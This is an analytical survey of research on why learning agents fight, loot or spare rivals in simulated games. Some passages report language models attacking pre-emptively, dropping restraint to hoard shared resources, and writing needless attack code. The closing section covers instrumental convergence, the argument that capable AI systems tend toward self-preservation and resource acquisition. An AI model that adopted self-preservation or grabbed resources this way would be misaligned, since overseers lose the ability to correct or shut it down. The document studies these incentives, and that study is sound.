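Some recent research on the game uses language models in place of agents that learn from scratch. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds Harvest and other social dilemmas in software that trains agents at least 50 times faster than the earlier software. Its versions include rooms with one entrance, which a single player can defend with the beam, and rooms with two entrances, which need two defenders.

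Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, gave groups of five language models a variant with hidden rules about which apples were valuable and how fast they grew back. Every group ran out of apples before the end of every trial, but a team of five copies of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, made them last much longer than the others did by waiting for regrowth. When one copy played beside four different models, it stopped waiting and noted, "Apples held back mostly go to others." Restraint benefits an agent only if it can count on eating what it saves, and driving rivals away is one way to ensure that.

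Another approach is to make aggression reduce an agent's reward. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), agents form opinions of the behaviour they see and share them with others, and an agent's resulting reputation changes its reward. Harvest became more peaceful and the agents gathered more apples. Because this changes the incentive, the result is little evidence about whether the original agents had any taste for fighting.

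### Crowding

Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, varied the number of agents instead of the supply of food. Their Survivor game lasts 200 steps and has 160 pieces of food in the centre of the map, each worth a reward of 5. When there were about 230 agents, they gathered food and did not set out to kill each other, and an average of 227 survived. When there were 630, those near the food rushed in to eat it, while those further away formed groups and attacked others. An average of 490 survived, which means more than a fifth died. The agents ate all the food in both cases.

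This appears to extend the Gathering result, since the larger population had about 0.25 pieces of food per agent and the smaller one about 0.7. It also fits the idea that an agent with poor prospects has little to lose by fighting, because an agent far from the centre of a crowded map could expect to eat nothing.

But the reward rules offer a simpler explanation. An agent loses 0.1 for attacking alone and gains 1 for attacking as part of a group. (The paper's main text is inconsistent, describing killing as both rewarded and slightly penalized.) An agent that can't reach the food can therefore still earn reward by joining an attack, even if the attack doesn't improve its access to food.

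The training objective supports the same conclusion. Khan and colleagues trained a single policy for all the agents to maximise the sum of their rewards. That sum stays the same when a killer eats food that its victim would have eaten, but every group attack adds to it. The experiment is good evidence that crowding changes where agents get their reward, but weak evidence that they killed to reduce competition. A version without the reward for group attacks, in which each agent learned only from its own reward, would be a much better test.

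A much larger simulation also leaves unclear whether killing pays by reducing competition or by providing loot. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated more than 60,000 agents with no reward. Agents that gathered enough resources produced slightly altered copies of themselves, so natural selection took the place of training. Agents with vision attacked fairly rarely, but about three-quarters of their attacks killed. A dead agent's resources stay where it fell, and the killer can eat them, so the same kill can provide food and remove a competitor.

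### Gathering with written policies

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write a program for playing a new version of Gathering. The map had ten players and about 120 places for apples, and two hits removed a player for 25 steps. All ten players ran the same program. The language model received the average reward per player and revised the program three times. In one condition it also received measures of how equal, sustainable and peaceful the outcome had been, but it was still told to maximise reward.

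With the reward alone, a representative program gave each player a strip of the map but also had a combat system. It fired whenever it could finish off a rival straight ahead, turned to finish off one to the side, chased wounded rivals up to eight squares away and opened fire on any that came within two. With the additional measures, the program divided the map by walking distance and never fired.

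Attacking gains almost nothing in this game. The score is an average over ten copies of one program, so an apple that one copy takes from another does not raise it, and every shot uses a step that could have been used to collect apples. The language model still wrote attacks into the program. These may have come from material about similar games in its training data, or from its instructions, which described the beam, supplied functions for finding "opponents" and included a ready-made function called "exploitative_action".

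The score also gave the model little reason to remove the attacks. Programs written by Claude together collected 3.47 apples per step with the reward alone and 3.53 with the additional measures, while those written by Gemini collected 4.58 and 4.59. Claude's results with the additional measures ranged from 1.60 to 4.58, so the difference for Claude is well within the noise. An attack routine that lowers the score so little can survive several rounds of revision even if it serves no purpose.

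## Removing a threat and taking loot

Unlike the game Gathering, the 2019 version of Neural MMO included danger and loot, although it rewarded agents with 1 per tick alive and gave no direct reward for stealing or killing.

### What a kill is worth in Neural MMO

Each agent has 10 health and chooses among three attacks. A melee attack does 10 damage to a rival one tile away, which kills it even at full health. Ranged and magic attacks reach farther but do less damage. Every point of damage also moves one point of food and one point of water from the victim to the attacker, a rule that Suarez and colleagues describe as an incentive to fight. The game shields new agents from attack for 15 ticks.

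One melee blow can therefore bring in 10 food and 10 water, if the victim has that much. A forest tile yields 5 food and then stays bare until it regrows, so the blow can replace harvesting two forest tiles and a trip to the water. Agents use up one food and one water per tick, according to Suarez and colleagues (2020), so the loot lasts ten ticks. For an agent that would otherwise starve after 50 ticks, ten more ticks raise its discounted return from 39.5 to about 45.3 (at γ = 0.99), a gain of roughly 6. An agent about to starve gains up to 9.6, and a well-fed one gains little.

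The attacker gets this loot for doing damage, whether or not the victim dies, so it can wound a rival, take the food and leave. Only the other two gains, less competition and less danger, depend on the victim's death, and the 2020 rules reduce the first of them. One new agent enters on every tick until the map holds 128, so a dead rival is replaced almost at once. The replacement starts in the entry area, though, probably not beside the killer, so the killer still faces somewhat less danger nearby.

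### Striking first

When a single blow kills, the agent that lands it first survives, so two agents that would both prefer peace can still end up fighting. Suppose two agents stand side by side and an undisturbed life is worth 100 to each. Killing the other lowers the attacker's return by 10, through lost foraging and exposure to third parties, and there is no loot. If both strike, each has an even chance of landing the first blow. The invented numbers below are one agent's expected return.

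| | The other holds fire | The other strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold fire | 100 | 0 |
| Strike | 90 | 45 |

An agent facing a peaceful neighbour gets 100 by holding fire and 90 by striking. If the neighbour is about to strike, the agent gets 0 by holding fire and 45 by striking. If the neighbour strikes with probability q, striking yields 90 − 45q and holding fire yields 100 − 100q, so striking is better once q exceeds about 0.18. Mutual peace and mutual attack are both stable, as in Kehagias's duel. The "fear" that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering was different, because a player there who shot back gained mainly by eating alone for a while.

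The economist Thomas Schelling studied this predicament with nuclear powers in mind in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side allows for the other's fears, even if both are rational and understand their situation.

Mutual fear can make everyone fight if agents differ in how much a first strike costs them. Take a large population in which 5% of agents always strike. The others prefer peace, but their cost of a successful first strike, which was 10 in the table, varies evenly between 0 and 40. For those with the lowest costs, a 5% chance of being attacked is reason enough to strike first, which raises the share of attackers to 11%. The higher risk leads more agents to strike, and the share climbs to 19%, 30%, 47%, 77% and finally 100%. If the costs instead range from 0 to 100, the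 share stops at 10%, so mutual fear doubles the number of attackers but does not make everyone fight.

A policy that trains among rivals who sometimes attack first will gradually learn to attack more, which makes the world more dangerous for the policies training alongside it. This doesn't require the agents to reason about each other.

### Keeping out of range

An agent that expects an attack can also walk away. Suppose keeping away means giving up some good foraging spots but guarantees a return of 85. Holding fire is then best when q is below 0.15, keeping away is best above that, and striking first is never best. If keeping away means giving up more, so that the guaranteed return is only 60, striking first is best for any q between 0.18 and 0.67. The amount of fighting that fear causes therefore depends heavily on how much an agent gives up by avoiding its neighbours.

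Distance mattered even more in the 2019 game, where agents could not hold fire. Suarez and colleagues mapped how a second agent's position changed the first agent's predicted lifetime. The maps looked like a bull's eye, with the first agent at the centre and a zone around it where a neighbour lowered that prediction.

The agents also learned to avoid others in worlds without combat, where the worst a neighbour could do was eat the food. Competition for food presumably explains some of the distance between agents in the combat worlds too, so fear of attack is probably not the whole explanation. The maps alone don't show how much of the distance is due to food.

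### Why a long future can favour war

*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) argues that a long shared future can favour war, although it is commonly thought to favour peace because there is more to lose. Researchers usually explain war by misperception, missing information or irrationality. Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume none of these and still find long-term rewards to war when doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow. A side that settles gets a share of what there is now but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

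A long future does not by itself make killing a rival worthwhile. Suppose two evenly matched agents share a patch that yields 1 unit of food per tick, half to each. If they fight to the death, half of one tick's food is wasted and the survivor has the whole patch from then on. Each agent swaps a certain half of the food for an even chance of all of it. These are equal on average, so the only effect of fighting is the wasted food, an expected loss of 0.25 units per agent whatever the discount factor.

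Now suppose each agent loses 0.05 per tick by guarding against the other, either by staying away from the best spots or by keeping its distance. A fight to the death ends that loss. Avoiding it in future ticks is worth 0.05 × γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 at γ = 0.8, 0.45 at γ = 0.9 and almost 5 at γ = 0.99. Fighting is the better choice for both agents once γ passes about 0.83. A treaty that both trusted would be better still, since it would end the loss without a death, but agents in a survival game usually have no way to make one.

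### Language models in a bare security dilemma

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a game that contains little besides this problem. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends after any period with an attack. Chupilkin gave the models a ranking of outcomes without scores. Attacking alone is best, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing is worst. Since attacking alone ranks above mutual restraint, this is a prisoner's dilemma. These players have greed as a motive to attack as well as fear, which is the only motive Schelling's players have.

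The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, all since superseded. Each played 20 games in each of four conditions, 320 in all. In the baseline, two agents played without knowing how many periods there would be. Of the other three conditions, one added a third agent, one announced that there would be exactly 10 periods, and one let the agents post public messages. The software stopped every game after 10 periods, so the announcement changed only what the agents knew.

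| Condition | Games ending in war, of 80 | Wars in period 1 | Wars with more than one attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 52 (65%) | 51 | 27 |
| Three agents | 65 (81%) | 59 | 51 |
| Known length | 80 (100%) | 60 | 52 |
| Public messages | 34 (42.5%) | 33 | 7 |

Every game of known length ended in war, even those played by Sonnet, which had kept the peace in all 20 of its baseline games. The textbook explanation is backward induction. In period 10, neither agent has a future to protect, so both attack. Since both expect that attack, they have no peace to preserve in period 9, and so on back to the start. Several of the models wrote out this argument, and Gemini concluded that attacking at once was the only consistent strategy.

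The argument is weaker here than in the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma, because an attack ends the game. Suppose that payoffs add up over the periods and are 4 for attacking alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual attack and 0 for being attacked. In period 9, an agent facing a peaceful opponent gets 4 by attacking and 5 by waiting (3 in that period and 2 in the last). Mutual restraint until period 10 and immediate war are then both stable, so the early periods are a game of Schelling's kind. Other numbers with the same ranking support the models' conclusion, but the prompt included no numbers. Even so, three-quarters of the games of known length ended in the first period.

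Adding a third agent raises the chance that somebody attacks. If each of two rivals has a 10% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one does is 19%, which would be just enough to make an agent with the payoffs in the earlier table attack. Chupilkin classed 34% of the models' written reasoning entries in three-agent games as precaution or pre-emption, against 28% in the baseline. In one such baseline entry, GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Chupilkin acknowledges that the reasoning a model wrote before choosing may not be what produced its choice.

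Allowing messages appears to have reduced wars, but the reduction had little to do with what the agents told each other. It came almost entirely in period 1, from 51 wars to 33. An agent could read a message only in the period after it was posted, so the agents had read none when they made those choices. Knowing that they would be able to communicate, or simply seeing communication mentioned in the prompt, seems to have been enough.

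### Loot in Sugarscape

In Neural MMO, Suarez and colleagues let agents learn through training whether stealing was worthwhile. Epstein and Axtell had earlier written an attack rule by hand for Sugarscape, a simulated society from their 1996 book. Its agents move around a grid gathering sugar, use some up on every step and die when they run out. An agent's leftover sugar is both its wealth and its strength. Each agent belongs to one of two tribes.

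*Sugar Scapes* (2024), a set of notes on the model, gives the combat rule. An agent looks along the four main directions as far as it can see. It rules out every site that holds a member of its own tribe or a wealthier member of the other tribe. It values each remaining site at the sugar there plus, if a rival occupies it, the rival's wealth up to a fixed limit. It then rules out sites where it would be open to retaliation, moves to the nearest of the most valuable sites left, kills any rival there and collects the site's value.

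Suppose a blue agent has 20 sugar and the limit on loot is 10. It sees an empty site with 4 sugar, worth 4; a red agent with 15 sugar on a site with 1, worth 11; and a red agent with 6 sugar on a site with 3, worth 9. The richer victim's site is worth the most, but another red agent, with 40 sugar, can reach it, and the blue agent would have only 31 after the kill. On the natural reading of the retaliation step, that makes the site too dangerous, so the blue agent kills the poorer rival instead.

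The victim is dead, so any retaliation must come from a bystander. Loot gives the killer some protection because it makes the killer stronger by the amount taken. For example, if the loot limit is 50, an attacker with 30 sugar that kills a rival holding 25 ends up with 55, which makes it safe from a bystander with 40.

The limit on loot also affects why agents attack. If it is zero, a kill brings only the sugar on the site, so an agent attacks a rival only because the rival is standing on the best spot. This is competition for food without plunder. As the limit rises, the victim's wealth matters more relative to the site.

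Brookings' page for *Growing Artificial Societies* describes histories with "violent expansionist phases" and peaceful periods. The agents follow the same rule in both, so a peaceful period does not mean they have become milder. They attack only when they can see a poorer member of the other tribe who is worth more than the free sugar nearby.

The rule is also less exact than it looks. Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, rewrote the model in a formal language because programmers disagreed about what its rules meant. Epstein and Axtell ran it on a computer that moved one agent at a time, in random order. If two agents can each kill members of the other's tribe, the order of moves decides who strikes first, so a version where all agents move at once can produce different results.

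### Whom a looter attacks

The best victim depends on whether the attacker wants loot or less competition. An agent that kills to reduce competition for food gains most by removing the rival that eats most from the agent's patch, even if that rival carries little. An agent that kills for loot gains most by attacking a rival that carries a lot and can't defend it. Such victims are scarce in Sugarscape because an agent's wealth determines its strength, so the most profitable target is often a rival only slightly poorer than the attacker. In Neural MMO, food and health are separate, so an agent can have plenty of food when it is close to death.

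Taking loot also benefits an agent when resources aren't scarce. Neural MMO's pools never run dry, so killing a rival leaves no more water for the killer, but stealing 10 water still saves it a walk to a pool. Because an agent gets loot as soon as its attack lands, even one with a low discount factor values the loot at nearly its full amount, whereas it would give little weight to months of undisturbed foraging.

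The 2019 experiments can't show whether agents learned to seek out such victims, because in the main combat runs the game aimed each attack at the agent with the lowest health. Suarez and colleagues wrote that rule into the game, so neither a recording of wounded agents being attacked nor a count of who got hit is evidence of learned predation. The rule also ignored how much food the target was carrying, so it wasn't a good rule for looting. Training did shape the style of attack and the movement. If agents walked towards weak neighbours more often than towards strong ones, that would be evidence that they had learned to prey on the weak.

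Later agents did choose their targets. In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) gave agents a reward of −1 for dying and 0 otherwise. With discounting, the penalty is smaller the later an agent dies, so this reward ranks lifetimes in the same order as a reward of 1 per tick. The agents first learned to forage and explore, then to fight one another, and finally to pick out passive scripted characters, which don't fight back and yield combat experience and equipment when defeated.

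That last step is the clearest evidence that loot can drive attacks. A passive character poses no threat, so the gain from killing it is the loot. But the effect was small. The trained fighters reached an average armour level of only 0.27 on small maps and got no armour on large ones.

In the same experiments, trained fighters placed among copies of themselves on small maps lived 52 ticks on average and killed 1.00 other agents each. With about one kill per life, most deaths must have been caused by other agents. Trained foragers, which never killed, lived 132 ticks. The pattern also held for hand-written programs: a forager lived 252 ticks, while a fighter that attacked agents it judged weaker and fled from stronger ones lived 77. Fighters had beaten foragers in the 2019 tournament, but a world of only fighters was worse for all of them.

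### How later versions changed the fighting

By 2020, accuracy and damage depended on combat skills, which agents improved by fighting. A winner was therefore stronger in its next fight, which is the kind of lasting advantage Garfinkel and Skaperdas had in mind. Attackers could still steal resources. To prevent large battles at the entry points, Suarez and colleagues designed a new map on which agents could attack only those near their own level. A small area around the entry point was completely safe and had almost no food.

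Liu, Suarez and colleagues (2023) report in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* that agents in the 2022 competition now obtained gold and items mainly by defeating scripted characters, which gave them less reason to rob each other. Agents now had 100 health and played in 16 teams. An attacker did 1.5 times the damage when using melee against ranged, ranged against magic or magic against melee.

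Another change was a damaging fog that, from tick 240, closed in on the map by one tile every 16 ticks. This left agents less and less room to keep their distance, whatever their neighbours did. In terms of the earlier example, the fog lowers the return from keeping away and so makes striking first more attractive.

Liu and colleagues also trained opponents for the entrants to play against. One, named "coward", never attacked a more capable rival first. It learned this from penalties its designers added to the reward, so its behavior is not evidence that agents rewarded only for surviving learn to avoid starting fights with stronger rivals.

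In version 2.0, released in 2023, the first blow no longer decides a fight. Every agent can hit from up to three tiles away. Neural MMO's *Game Wiki* gives an example in which a badly equipped agent attacks a well-equipped one. The attacker does 14 to 18 damage per hit and takes 27 and 32 in return. After two exchanges, the defender runs, uses a healing item and gets away. Striking first saves the attacker one hit in a fight that takes several, so fear is a much weaker reason to strike first than it was when one blow killed.

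Equipment matters much more. Damage is proportional to 15 / (15 + the defender's defence), and a tool adds 30 to defence, so an otherwise unprotected agent that carries one takes a third of the damage. Loot from one victim can therefore improve the odds against the next. The wiki lists foliage, water tiles and rations as the ways to refill food and water, with no mention of taking either from a wounded rival. An inventory holds 12 items, and an agent can't loot any more once its inventory is full.

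In *Neural MMO 2.0*, Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) also replaced the survival reward with user-defined tasks. They argued that the survival goal kept leading agents to settle on a few dominant strategies and leave much of the game unused.

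## Rules under which sparing a rival pays better

Changing the reward or the rule that ends the game can make a living rival worth more to an agent than a dead one. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Andrea Fanti trained pairs of agents in the same simulated room under different rules, and the agents learned to attack under some rules and not to attack under others.

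### When a kill ends the game for both

Each agent carries a short-range weapon and dies when its health reaches zero. Healing items lie on the floor, and some versions of the room contain breakable boxes. A circular safe zone moves and shrinks in stages until it disappears, and agents outside it steadily lose health. After that, an agent survives only as long as it keeps finding healing items.

The reward on each step is

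R = r_alive × (alive) + r_dead × (dead) + r_kill × (kills) + r_death × (died on this step)

"Kills" is the number of rivals the agent killed on that step, and each of the other brackets is 1 if its description holds and 0 otherwise. Fanti varied the four r values and the rule for ending an episode. He trained each version for 10 million steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and both agents used the same network.

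In the least competitive version, an agent's only reward was 1 for each step it stayed alive, and the episode ran until both agents were dead. These agents didn't look for each other but almost always attacked an opponent in range. Kills per episode rose early in training and then levelled off below one, but well above the level in the other two-player versions.

Fanti then added a reward of −1 for each step an agent was dead and ended the episode as soon as only one agent was left, after which kills almost vanished. With only healing items in the room, the agents swung their weapons freely when alone and nearly stopped when an opponent came within range. With boxes in the room as well, they attacked only the boxes.

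The new ending explains nearly all of this. With two agents, the −1 hardly matters because the episode ends as soon as one of them dies. Both receive 1 per step until then, and their returns differ by only 1. An agent that kills its rival therefore also ends its own rewards.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, isolates the same effect. An agent can move back and forth between two states or enter a third that ends the episode. It does best to continue if the reward per step is 1 and to stop at once if it is −1. With a negative reward per step, Fanti's rule for ending the game would have made killing the rival a quick way to stop the losses. Khan and colleagues did penalize their agents 0.01 per step, and 1 for dying. If the per-step penalty stops at death, an agent that found no food in a 200-step game, for example, would lose 2 by surviving and 1 by dying at the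 start, so it would have little reason to avoid a dangerous fight.

Fanti's agents learned to spare a rival but not to help it, although a stronger agent gains from doing either when the weaker one's death ends the episode for both. An agent can give a healing item to a neighbour, but Fanti reports that agents never did so and always used the items immediately. Giving is probably harder to learn because it takes a sequence of well-timed actions, while sparing a rival only requires not attacking.

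### What the survivor gains when the game goes on

Killing the other agent was probably worthwhile even in the version that ran until both agents were dead, because the survivor could collect all the remaining healing items and could no longer be attacked. Fanti saw no clear incentive to attack in that version, at least while the safe zone was large. The rules Fanti describes also include no penalty for swinging the weapon, so even a small gain could sustain the attacks.

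Much depends on how the game ends, as this invented example shows. Suppose two agents will each last another 100 steps if they leave each other alone, while an agent with all the healing items to itself will last 150. The table gives an agent's expected return at γ = 0.99. In the bottom row, the agents are equally likely to die first if they don't fight.

| Rules | Certain kill now | Even fight to the death now | Sparing the rival |
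| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per step alive, ends when both are dead | 78 | 39 | 63 |
| 1 per step alive, −1 when dead, ends when one is left | 1 | 0 | 63 |
| The same, plus 100 for a kill and −100 for dying | 101 | 0 | 45 |

In the top row, killing a rival is worthwhile if it doesn't fight back, but an even fight isn't. Peace is still fragile there, because an agent that holds fire won't get its 63 if the rival strikes on sight, and it may do better by striking too. In the middle row, the killer loses almost everything even if the rival doesn't fight back.

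The peace Fanti found also depended on there being only two agents. Fanti ran the same rules with two teams of two, where teammates shared their rewards and the episode ended when one team was left. These agents almost always attacked opponents in range. A likely reason is that killing one of two opponents doesn't end the episode, so the killer's team can keep earning rewards. In a game with ten separate agents that ends when one is left, only the last of the nine deaths would stop the killer from earning more.

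Later in training, the agents in teams spread out over the map, sometimes ignoring the safe zone. Fanti suggests they had learned that standing near others was dangerous, since an attack does much more damage than being outside the safe zone.

### A bonus that produced few kills

In Fanti's most competitive version, agents gained 100 for a kill and lost 100 for dying, and the episode still ended when one agent was left. Kills rose slowly but stayed close to zero. Some episodes ended with an early kill. In others, the agents never interacted and died after the zone forced them out or they wandered out by mistake.

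Fanti attributes this to the bonus being too small. Since a kill ends the episode, an agent does better to avoid early fights and keep collecting its reward for staying alive. That is true of the total score, because an agent that lives for 500 steps collects 500. But training discounted future rewards, and at γ = 0.99 the reward for staying alive is never worth more than 100. A guaranteed kill is worth about 100 whether the agent makes it now or much later, so waiting gains almost nothing.

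The penalty for dying may explain more. The two agents used the same network, so neither had a lasting advantage in skill, and in an even fight the kill bonus and the death penalty cancel out. With the table's numbers, fighting is worthwhile only for an agent that wins at least 73% of the time. Doubling the bonus to 200 would lower this threshold to about 48%, which supports Fanti's suggestion of a larger reward for kills.

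Fanti also points out that training was much shorter than in related work. The agents sometimes struggled to steer, and under these rules they often missed healing items in plain sight. Kills were still rising when training stopped. An agent has to fight competently before a kill bonus can reinforce much, so the low number of kills is weak evidence about what longer training would have produced.

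### Time alive, finishing rank and kills

In a three-way duel, players who only want to live can all rationally choose to miss every time. If each wants to be the only survivor, permanent peace satisfies none of them. A reward for time alive resembles the first case, since a rival's death matters only if it affects how long the agent lives. When the reward depends on finishing rank, the agent gains by outlasting its rivals, so their deaths matter directly. A bonus per kill rewards the agent even when the death doesn't otherwise help it, but only if it lands the final blow.

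The 2022 Neural MMO competition scored teams on both survival rank and kills. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the team that survived longest got 10 points, the next seven got 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the rest got nothing. Each final blow against another team's agent added 0.5. Finishing first instead of second was worth as many points as killing all eight members of an opposing team. A team stayed in the ranking until its last member died, so most kills added 0.5 points without immediately changing any team's rank.

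Most entrants concentrated on the 10 points and avoided fights. The entry realikun, which won every track, tried to defeat more opponents. Liu and colleagues argue that a more aggressive team can become much stronger by late in the game, when fighting becomes unavoidable and cautious teams are at a disadvantage. But aggression alone wasn't enough. Among the top three, passerby took more damage and survived less often than the cautious doublez, although it earned more combat points.

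Designers can also limit how many kills they reward. Suarez and colleagues' 2021 achievement system rewards players for reaching milestones. One of their examples is a medium-sized reward for defeating three other players, so a fourth kill earns nothing more under that milestone.

In the game in Williams (2006), *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation*, two tribes raced to stack bricks into towers, and the loser of a fight dropped its brick and could not act for a while. At first there was no direct reward for winning a fight, only the chance to take the brick and face less competition and danger. Williams tried stunning losers for 5, 20 and 50 seconds, but most agents did better by fetching bricks than by risking a fight, and combat was comparatively rare. Williams then added a reward of 1 for winning a fight, compared with 10 for placing a brick, and the agents fought as much as the design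 called for.

The agents' short horizon probably contributed to the early peace. They made a decision about every two seconds and discounted rewards by a factor of 0.75 per decision. Extending the stun from 20 to 50 seconds therefore added only about 6% to the discounted value of the rival's absence. The winner also shared that benefit with its tribe, which usually had ten members.

Penalties for losing also discourage fighting. *TABX* (2026) presents a simulator for team battles that gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and reports that the penalty often makes agents avoid combat. A tie at the time limit counts as a loss for the team in training, so that team is still penalized if both sides stay apart and unhurt.

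### Replacement, injury and retaliation

In the earlier model of a single fight, replacing the dead immediately raised the chance of winning needed to make an attack worthwhile from 0.24 to 0.83. If the replacement arrives after a delay, the threshold falls between these values. At γ = 0.99, the next ten steps account for less than 10% of the value of an endless future, and the next 100 steps account for about 63%. Removing a rival for 100 steps can therefore bring most of the benefit of removing it permanently.

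In Oasis, a game in Baker's (2020) *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, three agents have only enough food for two. Each gets a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and a large penalty for dying. A dead agent comes back at the edge of the map after 100 steps. According to Baker, it returns with full health, while the agents that killed it may still be injured. Those agents can then be the weaker side in the next fight.

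Injury can deter an attack even if the attacker wins. In Williams's game, any attack reduced the attacker's combat power to zero, and it then recovered by 0.1 with each decision. For about 20 seconds, the attacker was more likely to lose if another member of the enemy tribe arrived. An agent that would win a one-on-one fight might still do better not to attack when other enemies are nearby.

Retaliation deters killing less than it deters other harm, because a dead victim can't retaliate. It works only if the victim survives the first attack, returns to the game, or has others who will punish the killer.

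Baker studied retaliation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. Mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of 2 per round, and mutual defection gave 0. A player who defected against a cooperator got 4, and the cooperator lost 2. Against an opponent that answers one defection by defecting forever, steady cooperation earns 20 on average, while defecting at once earns only 4. Yet agents trained only on their own reward learned to defect constantly. Learners that meet only defectors never discover that cooperating earns more against an opponent that responds to it.

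Baker got a different result by randomising the agents' rewards during training. Each agent received a share of the others' rewards and had only uncertain information about the size of the shares. In the ordinary game afterwards, without sharing, these agents cooperated with each other and punished defectors.

Some of the agents also punished players for defecting against others. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while the third watched. When the watcher played, it defected far more often against a player that had always defected than against one that had always cooperated, although it had never played against either of them. A killer can expect this punishment after its victim is dead, but only from agents that have learned to give it. Agents trained without uncertainty about the shares did not learn it.

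### A rival as a future partner

In Oasis, two agents can team up to keep the third away from the food. Agents trained only for their own reward failed to team up, and all three died about equally often. Agents trained with random, uncertain reward sharing formed pairs, which gave partners a reason to spare each other, and died less often. Pairing did not protect the excluded agent, and in some groups a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths.

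A neighbour can also be worth keeping as a trading partner. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) built a game without combat in which four agents gather fruit and greens. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating both on the same step and 0.1 for eating only one. The two foods grow on opposite sides of the map, and a penalty for being in the dark brings the agents back to a campfire at night. There they learned to pair off and swap food, each dropping half a unit and picking up what its partner had dropped.

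Suppose the rules did allow killing, and a killer took all of its partner's food. Each agent brings 5 units of one kind of food to the fire and eats 0.1 units of each kind it holds on every step.

- Alone, it eats one kind for 50 steps and gets 5.
- If the partners swap half their food, each eats both kinds for 25 steps and gets 25.
- A killer eats both kinds for 50 steps and gets 50, but gets only 5 on each later day.

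Killing therefore gains 25 on the first day and loses 20 on every day after that. If future rewards aren't discounted and no other partner is available, sparing the partner is better when at least two more days of trade remain. Garbus and Pollack's agents swapped only about 1.5 units each per night instead of the ideal 2.5. At that rate, sparing a partner is better only if at least three more days remain.

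### Relatives

The reward can also include a rival's payoff directly. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent a string of made-up genes. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes the two shared. In a prisoner's dilemma, helping another agent then increases the helper's reward when the payoff it gives up is less than h times the payoff the other gains. This condition is known in biology as Hamilton's rule, and the agents' behaviour matched it.

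Under this rule, a kill that is sure to succeed is worthwhile only if the killer gains more than h times what the victim loses. In the earlier example with plentiful food, a harmless rival and loot of 5, the killer gains 5 and the victim loses a return of 50, so killing is worthwhile only if they share less than a tenth of their genes. Killing even a close relative can be worthwhile if the victim has very little life left.

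Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) observed both effects in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*. Their game starts with five agents, each of which founds a separate family. Agents gather food, eat one unit per step and produce identical offspring once they have stored enough. Two hits kill an agent, and the killer gets half of its food. On each step, an agent's reward is the number of living members of its family, including itself. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the family's future. An agent therefore loses reward by killing a relative but not by killing a stranger.

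Abrantes and colleagues divide the training into four eras. In the first, agents learned to survive and to attack whomever they met, which increased their reward because the founders were all unrelated. In the second, they gathered enough food to reproduce, so they often met relatives. They kept attacking, violence within families peaked, and average lifespan fell. The reward had favoured sparing relatives from the start, but the agents had not yet learned to distinguish them from non-relatives.

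They learned this in the third era. Attacks became selective, and lifespan rose to its highest level.

In the fourth, old, infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them. Agents become infertile after age 40 and die by 50, so an old agent loses little by dying early. If it holds 20 units of food, its killer gets 10, the same amount a parent gives a newborn. Lifespan fell again, but the population grew.

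To check whether killing relatives helped the family, Abrantes and colleagues blocked all attacks within one family and compared its size over 90 test episodes. The family did worse in the long run without the killings. The same test before the fourth era gave the opposite result, so whether the killings helped depended on which relatives the agents killed.

The main account of the eras comes from training with a slightly different reward, based on the food that relatives collected. The same eras appeared with the original reward, though less smoothly. Families developed at different speeds, and the slower ones twice disrupted the whole population when they caught up.

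Sparing relatives helped large families grow at the expense of smaller ones, because members of large families met mostly friendly neighbours. After roughly the first 100 steps of an episode, the variety of families shrank faster when agents could recognise relatives than when they couldn't.

In another version, agents carried 32 genes and needed a mate. Getting close to an unrelated agent often led to an attack, but an agent that kept too far away might never find a partner. The trained agents seemed to solve this by gathering in one part of the map once they were fertile. Such a game could produce more complicated loyalties than fixed teams do, such as one agent being friendly to two others that are hostile to each other. Rosseau and colleagues do not think Abrantes and colleagues' results clearly show such loyalties yet.

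## Whether the incentive holds for almost any goal

An agent's goal affects its incentive to kill. For example, an agent has a reason to spare its relatives if it is rewarded for their survival, and a reason to hunt if it is rewarded for each kill. But some AI researchers argue that certain means are useful for nearly any goal. If killing rivals were one of them, changing the reward would seldom remove the incentive to fight.

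### From staying alive to killing

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would have an incentive to preserve themselves and amass resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, illustrate this with a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. The system doesn't value survival in itself, but the universe would contain fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it. In 2012, Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

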